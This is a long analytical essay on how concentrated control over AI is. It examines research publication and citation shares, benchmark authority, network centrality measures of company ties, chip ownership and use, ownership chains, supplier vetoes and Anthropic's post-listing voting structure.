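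Maganur and Kejriwal take this as evidence of a continuing and perhaps deepening divide. But random pairing is an odd standard, because people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution. Two universities in the same city would probably score well below 1 too. The trend is more informative than the level, and it is nearly flat, with no significant change in machine learning or computational linguistics and a small rise in human-computer interaction. This gives little support to the idea that the boom in generative AI has driven the two sectors apart.

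### Citations and influence

Companies have a much larger share of citations than of papers. In the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, the five companies have 30% of the papers but 60% of the citations, and Google DeepMind alone has 35%. These are shares among eleven organisations that are all American or American-owned, so they leave out Chinese companies and universities.

Gnewuch and Ruas find a similar pattern for funding. The median industry-funded paper in their corpus has 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Their headline result, that 12% of industry-funded papers are highly cited compared with 4% of publicly or non-profit-funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones, is less reliable. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations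 each, so a "highly cited" paper needs 570 citations in the industry group, 893 in the public and non-profit group, and 380 in the unfunded group. The ratio also tends to shrink as a group grows, which favours the industry group because it is the smallest.

The medians are a fairer comparison, though funding may not cause the gap. The correlation between funding type and citations is only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas say this accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

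They also describe industry-funded research as insular, but their finding doesn't show that it is unusually closed to outside work. They measure the share of its citations that industry-funded work gives to other industry-funded work, and subtract the average share that all three groups give it. The difference is about two percentage points. Because the average includes the industry group itself, the gap between industry-funded work and the average of the other two groups is about three points. That is a modest preference, and both of the other groups favor their own work more strongly.

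Funding acknowledgements also miss much of what companies do. Researchers at Google may see no need to thank Google for money, so the method is probably a better measure of company influence on outside researchers than of the companies' own output.

Citing a company's paper also doesn't mean following the company's decisions. One of the most-cited company papers introduces PyTorch, Meta's free software library for machine learning, and people who cite it have used the library for their own purposes. For a more direct measure, Cottier and colleagues listed the techniques behind the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 and traced who had published each one first. Google's techniques, even without DeepMind's, were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's appeared about a third as often. This comes closer to measuring influence over how people build AI, but it only works while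 developers document their models.

Lu and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient of citations across computer science papers rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The coefficient measures how unevenly citations are spread among papers, so it shows that researchers converged on fewer ideas but not who chose those ideas.

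### Who writes the tests

Companies and universities can also steer research by writing benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. A team that wants to claim progress has to do well on tests that others recognise. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, gave each benchmark a weight based on its citations c and the number of users s who had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub:

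$$a_b = \log(1 + c_b) + 0.25\,\log(1 + s_b)$$

They then divided each benchmark's weight equally among the institutions behind it. They call the result "authority", although it measures attention, not the right to make decisions. Of the 424 institutions, the top one holds about 31% of this authority and the top three hold about 49%. In the same study, the most prolific model developer accounts for only 17% of models, so by this measure influence over testing is more concentrated than model-making.

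However, the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports an HHI of 0.042, equivalent to about 24 equal holders. But the 31% share alone contributes 0.096 to the HHI, and the top three shares bring it to at least 0.11, equivalent to at most nine equal holders. The Gini coefficient is 0.89 in the main analysis and 0.675 in a later check. Cebrian and colleagues also asked a language model to supply each author's institution from the author's name and the title and year of their paper, and such a model may well guess famous institutions too often. The ranking is plausible, but the 31% needs checking against the printed affiliations.

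Their estimates suggest that concentration is falling, but are also consistent with no change. In their simulation, concentration fell sharply when even a few new benchmarks kept appearing, while discouraging the use of worn-out tests made little difference.

### Individual researchers

Almost all of these figures concern organisations, but the claim about AI is also about a few people, and published research gives that part little support. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. In its collection, 4,564 authors (22%) have more than one paper. The other 78% have just one, compared with about 60% under Lotka's inverse-square law. The study leaves these one-time authors out of its author network because the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. That is reasonable for studying how the two communities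 connect, but a measure of concentration would have to include them, since the remaining 4,564 are by definition the more persistent researchers.

Authorship of mathematics papers written with AI looks even more scattered, at least over the six months that Jin and colleagues studied. More than 95% of the 2,764 authors appeared on only one or two papers.

In benchmark research, an institution can have far more connections than any one person. Cebrian and colleagues built a network of benchmarks, authors and institutions, and measured the share of other members each one connects to directly. Google connects to 17.5% of them, and the best-connected author to 0.7%. Some of that gap is inevitable, because Google's connections include those of everyone who works there. A few individuals matter more as links between other members. In the densely connected core of 390 members, two authors each lie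 on more than 3.5% of the shortest paths between the others.

Prolific authors may be gaining more direct power over what other people publish at the main conferences. Several conferences, including ICLR and ICML, now require people who submit more papers to review more papers. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about a third of all papers. As the rule became stricter, accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. The model is simple and its settings are hand-picked, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

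### Why papers and models disagree

Industry made over 90% of notable models in 2025, while its share of papers is small and either flat or falling. Both can be true if companies build more but publish less of their work. The most direct evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report on Google DeepMind. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the laboratory had held back work that made Google's models look weak, and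 work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

This evidence comes from unnamed staff and covers only one laboratory. For the others, the information they don't publish is better evidence than any known rule. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how long they trained them. Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of only 64 papers from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic over more than five years.

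Those two numbers also show why sector totals are a poor test of secrecy. Maganur and Kejriwal found more than 7,000 company-only preprints in a similar period, so industry's share would barely have moved even if OpenAI and Anthropic had published nothing. A fall in that share needs another explanation too, such as companies skipping conferences to save time and money, or universities publishing more. The DeepMind story also fits the timing poorly, because industry's share of conference papers began to fall several years before the report appeared.

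Secrecy probably affects which papers are published more than how many. A six-month embargo by itself only moves papers into the next year's count, so the total dips once and then recovers. But if laboratories hold back the papers most useful to competitors, the ones they publish will matter least at the frontier. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* raises the similar possibility that the industry papers still reaching conferences are essentially academic work. Counts of published papers would then cover a part of company research that has little to do with frontier models.

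A better test would divide the number of papers each developer publishes per year, including those on its website, by the size of its research staff. If a company grows from 200 researchers to 2,000 and still publishes 20 papers a year, it has become far more secretive.

### Author lists of model reports

A developer that publishes little else may still list the people who made a new model in the report that accompanies it. These lists have grown, and some no longer appear on the title page. The 2017 Transformer paper has eight authors, OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper has 31, and Google's 2022 PaLM paper has 67. Cottier and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report with "OpenAI" as its author.

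The preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal collected show the same growth. Company-only papers had 4.6 authors on average in 2021 and 8.0 in 2024. The standard deviation grew much faster, from about 3 authors to about 34. Most of these papers therefore still have teams of ordinary size, and a very few have enormous ones. Two papers with a thousand authors each would account for nearly all of the spread in 2024.

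Long author lists can make control look widely shared when it isn't. If all 67 PaLM authors get equal credit, the effective number of holders is 67, but only because the calculation assumes equal shares. If five people led the project and deserve half of the credit between them, the effective number drops to about 18. We can't tell from the list of names which figure is better.

Contribution statements help a little in identifying who made decisions. The GPT-4 report groups its contributors by area, including pretraining and deployment, and identifies some as leads. Being listed as a lead is reasonable evidence that someone shaped technical choices in that area, and therefore research direction. It is much weaker evidence that they decided on release or safety thresholds. The deployment lead may have decided when the model was ready, or may have worked to a date the chief executive had already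 chosen. A director who approved the budget has no technical contribution to list. If someone's objection stops a model altogether, there may be no report to record it.

Author lists are better at showing how people move between companies. Dario Amodei, the last of the 31 names on the GPT-3 paper, now runs Anthropic. Rewon Child is listed on that paper and on Google's PaLM paper from two years later. A count by company treats OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as separate, but some people have helped build models at more than one of them.

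## Mapping company ties and computing power

Frontier developers are connected by investments, chip rentals and shared founders, as well as by people who change employers. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Since May 2026, Anthropic has also rented chips from SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival laboratory xAI, now part of SpaceX. Measures based on shares of papers or models omit these ties. Network analysis can include them, although a company with many ties does not necessarily make any of the decisions.

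### Measures of position

A network consists of nodes, here companies or people, and the ties between them, such as supply contracts, investments or shared directors. Centrality measures rate how important each node's position in the network is, and they often rank the same nodes differently.

Companies A, B and C all trade with one another, and so do D, E and F. Company X trades only with C and D and is the sole link between the two groups.

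Degree is the number of direct ties a node has. C and D have three each, and the other five companies, including X, have two. Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through a given node v:

$$b(v)=\frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here n is the number of nodes, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. The six companies other than X form 15 pairs. Nine of those pairs have one company in each triangle, and their shortest paths all run through X, so X's betweenness is 9/15, or 0.6. C and D each have a betweenness of 8/15.

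X therefore has few ties but the highest betweenness, and it could delay or charge for anything that moves between the two groups. But if C and D sign a contract with each other, X's betweenness drops from 0.6 to zero. X's power depends on how hard that contract would be to arrange, which the network does not show.

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, treats a node as important if important nodes point to it:

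$$PR(i)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{j\to i}\frac{PR(j)}{k_j}$$

N is the number of nodes, kⱼ is the number of ties leaving node j, and d is usually 0.85. If every tie in the example runs both ways, C and D each score 0.183, and the other members of the triangles each score 0.127. X, the company with the highest betweenness, has the lowest PageRank, at 0.125.

SpringRank is for ties with a direction, such as supply. Each tie acts like a spring that is at rest when the supplier sits exactly one step above the customer, and the method finds the scores s that leave the least total tension:

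$$H(s)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j-1)^2$$

Aᵢⱼ is the number of ties from supplier i to customer j. Companies further upstream have higher scores. If a chip maker supplies a cloud company and the cloud company supplies a laboratory, the chip maker's score is one step above the cloud company's, which is one step above the laboratory's.

Community detection looks for groups with more ties inside them than chance would produce. The Louvain algorithm does this by searching for the division with the highest modularity:

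$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

L is the number of ties inside group c, d is the total degree of its members and m is the number of ties in the whole network. In the example, the best division puts X in one of the triangles and scores 0.37. Putting X in either triangle gives the same score, so the algorithm picks one arbitrarily, and a reader who sees only the result might think X belongs to that triangle.

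### A map of the AI supply chain

Cen and colleagues made the largest public map of these ties. They began with 36 developers or providers of large models, from Google and OpenAI to much smaller companies such as Numenta. For each one, and for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for its name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". The searches produced over 13,000 documents. They ran a language model over each document twice to extract pairs of actors, with the type, direction and status of each relationship.

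Cen and colleagues then merged different names for the same organisation, so that DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini all became Google. They dropped individual people and any actor that appeared fewer than three times, and counted repeated reports of the same type of tie within a month as one. That left 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties. The leaders depend on the measure:

| Rank | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Reach within two steps | SpringRank (supply only) |
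|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google (1,345) | Google (0.163) | OpenAI (0.051) | Nvidia (1,817) | TSMC (1.60) |
| 2 | Nvidia (1,163) | Nvidia (0.120) | Nvidia (0.044) | Google (1,773) | Groq (1.41) |
| 3 | Microsoft (1,031) | Microsoft (0.115) | Google (0.044) | Microsoft (1,737) | Crusoe (1.25) |
| 4 | OpenAI (981) | OpenAI (0.086) | Anthropic (0.041) | Amazon (1,660) | GMI Cloud (1.19) |
| 5 | Anthropic (771) | Anthropic (0.071) | Microsoft (0.034) | Anthropic (1,598) | IREN (1.16) |

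The same five companies lead on degree, betweenness and PageRank, so the choice among these measures hardly matters. Reach, the number of actors within two steps downstream, differs little among the large companies. Google has more than six times as many ties as xAI but only one and a half times the reach, because a single tie to any of the largest companies puts much of the network within two steps.

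Cen and colleagues point each supply tie from supplier to customer. If they used the standard PageRank formula, scores pass from suppliers to their customers, so a high score would reflect dependence on important suppliers at least as much as power over others. This would explain why Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has a PageRank of only 0.011 when they count supply ties alone, while OpenAI has 0.033 with a similar number of ties.

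SpringRank produces a completely different list. Chip makers and data-centre companies come first, led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while the US government, the US military and Uber are near the bottom. ASML, which sells TSMC the machines that print its chips, is missing from the top, perhaps because the ranking includes only actors with at least 50 ties. An upstream company doesn't necessarily have control. Crusoe and GMI Cloud outrank every frontier developer, but few people would say that either decides the course of AI.

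### How concentrated is the network?

Cen and colleagues also calculated concentration among companies, using each company's share of all ties.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79% | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 18.4 |
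| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 27.6 |

Computing hardware is the most concentrated part, which fits what is known about the chip market. The effective numbers are hard to interpret because each tie is counted at both ends. If one monopolist supplies a thousand customers who have no other ties, the monopolist has half of all the tie-ends and the customers share the other half. The HHI is then about 0.25 and the effective number is about 4, although it should be 1 in a market with one seller. The effective number of 18.4 for hardware therefore can't be compared with one based on sales or chips. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration.

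They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their results don't support this. They calculated the Gini, the top tenth's share and the effective number for three-month periods from December 2022 to June 2026, and report that all three trend roughly upward. A rising Gini means more inequality, but a rising effective number means less concentration, as their own definition implies.

All three can rise together when an industry grows. If an industry goes from ten companies with ten ties each to 15 companies with 100 ties each and 500 newcomers with one each, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.72 and the top tenth's share from 10% to 77%, but the effective number also rises, from 10 to about 27. The industry has gained many small companies, but it also has more large ones. Something similar probably happened here, since the map gained actors steadily over these years. As with counts of models,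 the effective number is the better guide, and it indicates falling concentration.

The way the data were collected may affect the results more than any of these formulas. A company outside the 36 seeds appears only if a document about a seed mentions it, so the seeds look more central than they may be. The search also returned at most 60 results a month for each seed, whether it was Numenta or OpenAI, so the seeds look more equal than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Repeating the search with 36 chip and cloud companies as seeds would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of seeds.

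Cen and colleagues take the effective number for models, 27.6, being below 36 as a sign of both concentration and fairly good coverage. But the low number doesn't show good coverage, because a search that found only the biggest deals of the biggest developers would also produce one.

Press coverage affects the results too. Yahoo Finance supplied 19% of the pages, TechCrunch 11% and LinkedIn 9%, and all the searches were run in English from San Francisco. Private contracts are missing, and about 80% of the ties rest on a single document. Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45; one had the wrong status, and they could no longer check the other four. This suggests the recorded ties are mostly accurate, but the check doesn't measure how many real ties the search missed.

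Finally, the map counts ties without weighting them. The data link Microsoft and OpenAI through investment in all 48 months, partnership in 47 and supply in 39, for a total of at least 134 ties. The investment tie appears every month because journalists kept mentioning investments Microsoft had already made. TSMC has only 158 supply ties in total, although its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

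The communities should be interpreted with similar caution. The Louvain algorithm put OpenAI in a group with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic in one with Amazon, Palantir and US federal agencies. These groups should not be read as rival blocs, because 55% of all ties cross from one community to another. Google, for example, is in a different community from Anthropic but has ties to it in 44 of the 48 months. Another community contains both the United States and Huawei, even though the US government has imposed severe trade restrictions on the company. This is possible because the network for this analysis included regulation, disputes and security incidents as ties, so the communities group actors that have a lot to do with each other, including as opponents.

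### Who owns the chips

Computing power can be roughly measured. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated peak speed. This unit ignores memory and software, so owners with equal totals may not get equal use from their chips.

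Another summary by Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The share is uncertain by several percentage points, but both summaries show a rise of similar size.

Individual holdings give a better measure than the top-five share. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates for each company: about 5 million H100-equivalents for Google, 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Epoch AI adds about 0.85 million for the cloud company CoreWeave and 0.55 million for xAI. The world total was roughly 20 million. The HHI for these seven is

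$$\frac{5^2+3.5^2+2.5^2+2.25^2+1^2+0.85^2+0.55^2}{20^2}\approx 0.126$$

The unlisted owners make little difference to the effective number of owners. If countless small owners hold the remaining 4.3 million, the effective number is 7.9. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no unlisted company should be bigger. If five more companies of its size held the remainder, the effective number would be 7.4.

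Errors in the large holdings matter more. Nvidia does not publish its sales to each customer, but it has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Google relies mainly on its own chips, TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. At the low end of that range, the effective number of owners would rise from 7.9 to 8.6.

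Chinese companies own just over 5% by the same estimates, but this leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 0.3 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. At the upper end, China's share would be about 13%, roughly the same as Amazon's. The five American companies' share would stay the same, because Epoch AI assumes the smuggled chips came from smaller buyers.

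### Who uses the chips, and who decides how

Epoch AI says it estimates chip ownership to describe which companies control the world's AI computing power. But it credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and a cloud company that has rented out its chips on a three-year lease can't freely use them for something else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates use by five frontier developers. The table gives both ownership and use, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

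| Company | Owned | Used by its frontier laboratory | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | no estimate | |
| Amazon | 2.5 | no estimate | |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | no estimate | |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |

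OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly half of the computing power the five laboratories use, but almost none of what companies own. No single laboratory dominates use. The effective number of users is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5, and it would still be 3.6 if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at the bottom of theirs.

Together the five laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, assuming a three-month delay between sale and installation. On that estimate, their share was 38%. With a six-month delay, about 12 million would have been running and their share would be 51%. The rest went to smaller developers, to other kinds of AI, and to systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

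Use of computing power is becoming more concentrated, and the evidence for this is better than for the network as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic's use grew nearly fivefold, from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 2.9 million a year later, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20% of the total grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since chip production would have to keep pace.

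A developer may not control how the chips running its models are used. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, with computing power equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI doesn't decide how many chips Microsoft uses for this, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research. OpenAI has also not received a share of the revenue from this service since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

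Google owns its AI laboratory, DeepMind, but the two still compete for chips. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) describes researchers with speculative projects competing against paying customers. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for allocating chips to the most important priorities. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that company leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. According to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, describes an internal market that rations chips by managers' seniority.

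If Etzioni is right, a few senior managers determine much of Google's research direction by deciding whose experiments can run, even if they never choose a research method. Because Anthropic is a Google customer, they also help decide how fast it can grow. But they have less freedom than the ownership figures suggest. In spring 2026, Google Cloud had a backlog of over $460 billion in contracted work, and DeepMind can't use chips promised to customers, even if Pichai later wants it to.

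### Ties between people

Cen and colleagues removed individual people from their analysis, so their map can't show how staff, founders and directors connect the companies. Mapping these ties requires a separate network with two kinds of node, people and companies. Two companies are connected if at least one person belongs to both.

This conversion exaggerates the role of people and funds connected to many companies. A person or fund connected to m companies creates m(m − 1)/2 ties among them, so an investor in five laboratories creates ten ties. A common correction gives each of these ties a weight of 1/(m − 1), so a fund with stakes in five laboratories adds a total of 1 to each laboratory's connections, the same as a fund with stakes in two.

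Staff moves are the most visible connection between companies. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several top researchers, including a co-leader of the Gemini models, left Google for competing laboratories. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a company. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites reports that many researchers were frustrated by their limited access to Google's chips while the company sold chips to Anthropic. If this frustration contributed to the departures, Google's decisions about chips also affected where researchers worked.

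A count of staff moves between laboratories is of little use unless it accounts for laboratory size and each person's role. Twenty departures are 1% of a laboratory with 2,000 researchers but 10% of one with 200, and twenty junior engineers matter less to a competitor than one person who led a major training run. No published count seems to make both adjustments for all the frontier developers. Most of the available evidence is news about famous people, whose moves are the most likely to be reported.

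It is also unclear whether a large flow of people between companies would indicate more concentration or less. If the same few hundred researchers circulate among five companies, those companies probably share more ideas and assumptions than they would if researchers rarely moved. But this movement also limits what executives can impose, because researchers who dislike a decision can leave for a competitor. This limit is weak. Several Google employees publicly said they had resigned over the company's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, but the agreement was still in place in August.

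Founders also link the companies. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection AI, and now leads AI at Microsoft. Elon Musk helped found both OpenAI and xAI. These shared origins don't establish joint control. Musk has sued OpenAI, for example, but a network based only on founders would still show the two as closely connected.

Shared directors, which sociologists call interlocks, would be stronger evidence because directors have a formal say in decisions. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft until he left OpenAI's in 2023. American antitrust law generally forbids one person from being a director of two competing corporations, so interlocks between rival developers should be rare whether or not the companies act independently. Links through suppliers and investors are easier to find. Nvidia, for example, has invested in both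 OpenAI and xAI and sells chips to each.

### Following ownership through several companies

A direct stake can understate an owner's power. Suppose an investor owns 60% of company A, which owns 60% of B, which owns 60% of C. The investor has a claim on only 21.6% of C's profits (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), but controls C because it can win a majority vote at each company.

The best-known attempt to trace such chains on a large scale is *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), by Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston. They studied the owners of 43,060 transnational corporations. Leaving aside corrections for loops, their measure of the total control c held by owner i is

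$$c_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,(v_j+c_j)$$

Here vⱼ is the size of company j, measured by revenue, and Cᵢⱼ is the control that i's direct stake gives it over j. The cⱼ term adds whatever j controls in turn. The result depends on how a stake converts into control. A threshold rule counts a majority stake as full control and a smaller one as none, while a linear rule counts a 30% stake as 30% control.

Vitali and her colleagues found that 737 owners held 80% of the control over the value of all these corporations. A tightly connected core of 147 companies, most of them financial institutions, held nearly 40%.

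Critics accepted much of the map but doubted that it showed control. Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems, objected in *New Scientist* in 2011 that the analysis equates ownership with control, although fund managers hold most shares and may not influence what the companies do. The 147 companies also had no obvious way to act together, so adding up their control measures the power they would have if they agreed, which they might never do.

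For AI, the method would be most useful where ownership stakes are large and public. Google owns DeepMind outright, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the parent company has control in both cases. Meta's control over Scale AI, which has prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors, is much less clear. Meta owns 49% of the company, which the threshold rule counts as no control and the linear rule counts as 49% control. Which answer is better depends on who owns the other 51% and what the contract says.

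A long chain of small stakes is poor evidence that anyone controls the company at the end of it. Cen and colleagues describe a chain that runs from Microsoft to the Abu Dhabi company G42, from G42 to MGX, an investment firm G42 helped to found, and from MGX to OpenAI. If each stake in that chain were 10%, Microsoft's indirect claim on OpenAI would be 0.1%, which is negligible beside the stake it holds directly. Such chains are still a good reason to worry about inflated valuations, because the same money can appear in several companies' results.

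### When a supplier or investor can stop a decision

A supplier has a veto over a decision only if it can withhold something the decision requires and the developer can't replace in time. Suppose a developer rents 40% of its computing power from one cloud company, 35% from a second and 25% from a third, and wants to start a training run that needs 70% of the total. If either of the two larger suppliers pulls out, less than 70% remains and the run can't go ahead. Each is therefore a blocking set, the smallest group whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. The smallest supplier can't block the run alone, because 75% would remain.

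The laboratory can remove both vetoes by adding suppliers until none provides more than 30%. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction by adding Google and Amazon to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Its suppliers may be more powerful as a group than they were in 2023, but each one probably has less power over OpenAI than Microsoft did then.

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is a useful test because some of the terms are public. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserves the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The formal press release did not contain this clause, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk would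 judge what counts as harm.

SpaceX's ordinary right to cancel is more important than the clause that attracted attention, because SpaceX can cancel without alleging any harm. In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk describes the agreement as a 180-day lease, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and says SpaceX might need the chips back if computing power gets very tight. The main data centre in the deal has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

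This gives SpaceX some power over Anthropic's next large training run, but much less over whether Anthropic releases a model it has already trained, because Anthropic could release it well before the 90 days ran out. SpaceX would also lose $15 billion a year by cancelling, which makes the threat less believable unless it can quickly find another tenant or use the chips itself. However, Anthropic might avoid a decision it expects Musk to dislike. SpaceX would then have influenced the decision without cancelling, and no record of the contract would show it.

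Investors can influence a developer more with money they have promised than with money they have already paid, because threatening to take money back rarely stops a decision. Cen and colleagues found reports in February 2026 that Nvidia, which had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, was now close to investing about $20 billion. A developer that had planned a training run around the larger sum would have to change the plan, even if Nvidia had no vote on it. An investor with voting shares, a board seat or a contractual right of consent can do more, depending on the terms. ASML, for example, bought about 11% of the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 and received a seat on its strategic committee. The seat is advisory, so it lets ASML argue against a decision but not block it.

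A government can sometimes block a sale that both the supplier and the customer want. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia got permission to sell them in China. Cen and colleagues record this as a proposed supply tie from Nvidia to ByteDance, which does not include the government that could stop the sale.

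## Reading who has the right to decide

Indices based on shares, such as the HHI, do not show when one shareholder gains a majority and so wins every ordinary vote. Formal authority has many such thresholds, because charters, share classes, board rules and safety policies specify how many votes or signatures a decision needs. Measuring formal authority therefore requires working out which groups can meet those requirements.

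### From votes to power

Suppose that A, B, C and D hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and that a proposal needs 51 to pass. Seven groups can pass it. A member is critical if the group would lose without that member's votes.

| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
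| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s, is each holder's share of these critical positions:

$$\beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

Here ηᵢ is the number of winning groups in which holder i is critical. A is critical five times, B and C three times each, and D once, so their power is 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50% more votes than C but the same power, because C could replace B in any winning group.

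Now suppose A buys five votes from B and six from C, so that A, B, C and D hold 51, 25, 14 and 10. The HHI of votes rises only from 0.30 to 0.35, and the effective number of holders falls from 3.3 to 2.8. But A can now decide every vote alone, so its Banzhaf index is 1 and the others' are 0. The effective number calculated from Banzhaf shares therefore falls from 3.3 to 1.

The deciding set is the smallest group whose agreement is enough to make a decision. Before the purchase, it had two members, A and either B or C. The blocking set is the smallest group whose refusal is enough to stop a decision, and it also had two members. For example, A and D could block a decision because B and C together have only 50 votes. After the purchase, A is the only member of both sets.

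The deciding set and the blocking set can differ greatly in size. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, the team asks every station in turn, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket. A launch therefore has a deciding set of everyone and a blocking set of one person.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of holders as equally likely, so it measures the power that the rules give each holder before accounting for who agrees with whom. This assumption is unrealistic for co-founders or siblings, who often vote together. On a board where each director has one vote, the index gives every director the same power, so the deciding set is more informative.

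### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. It has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with the ones those founders use. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes what each class can do:

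| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

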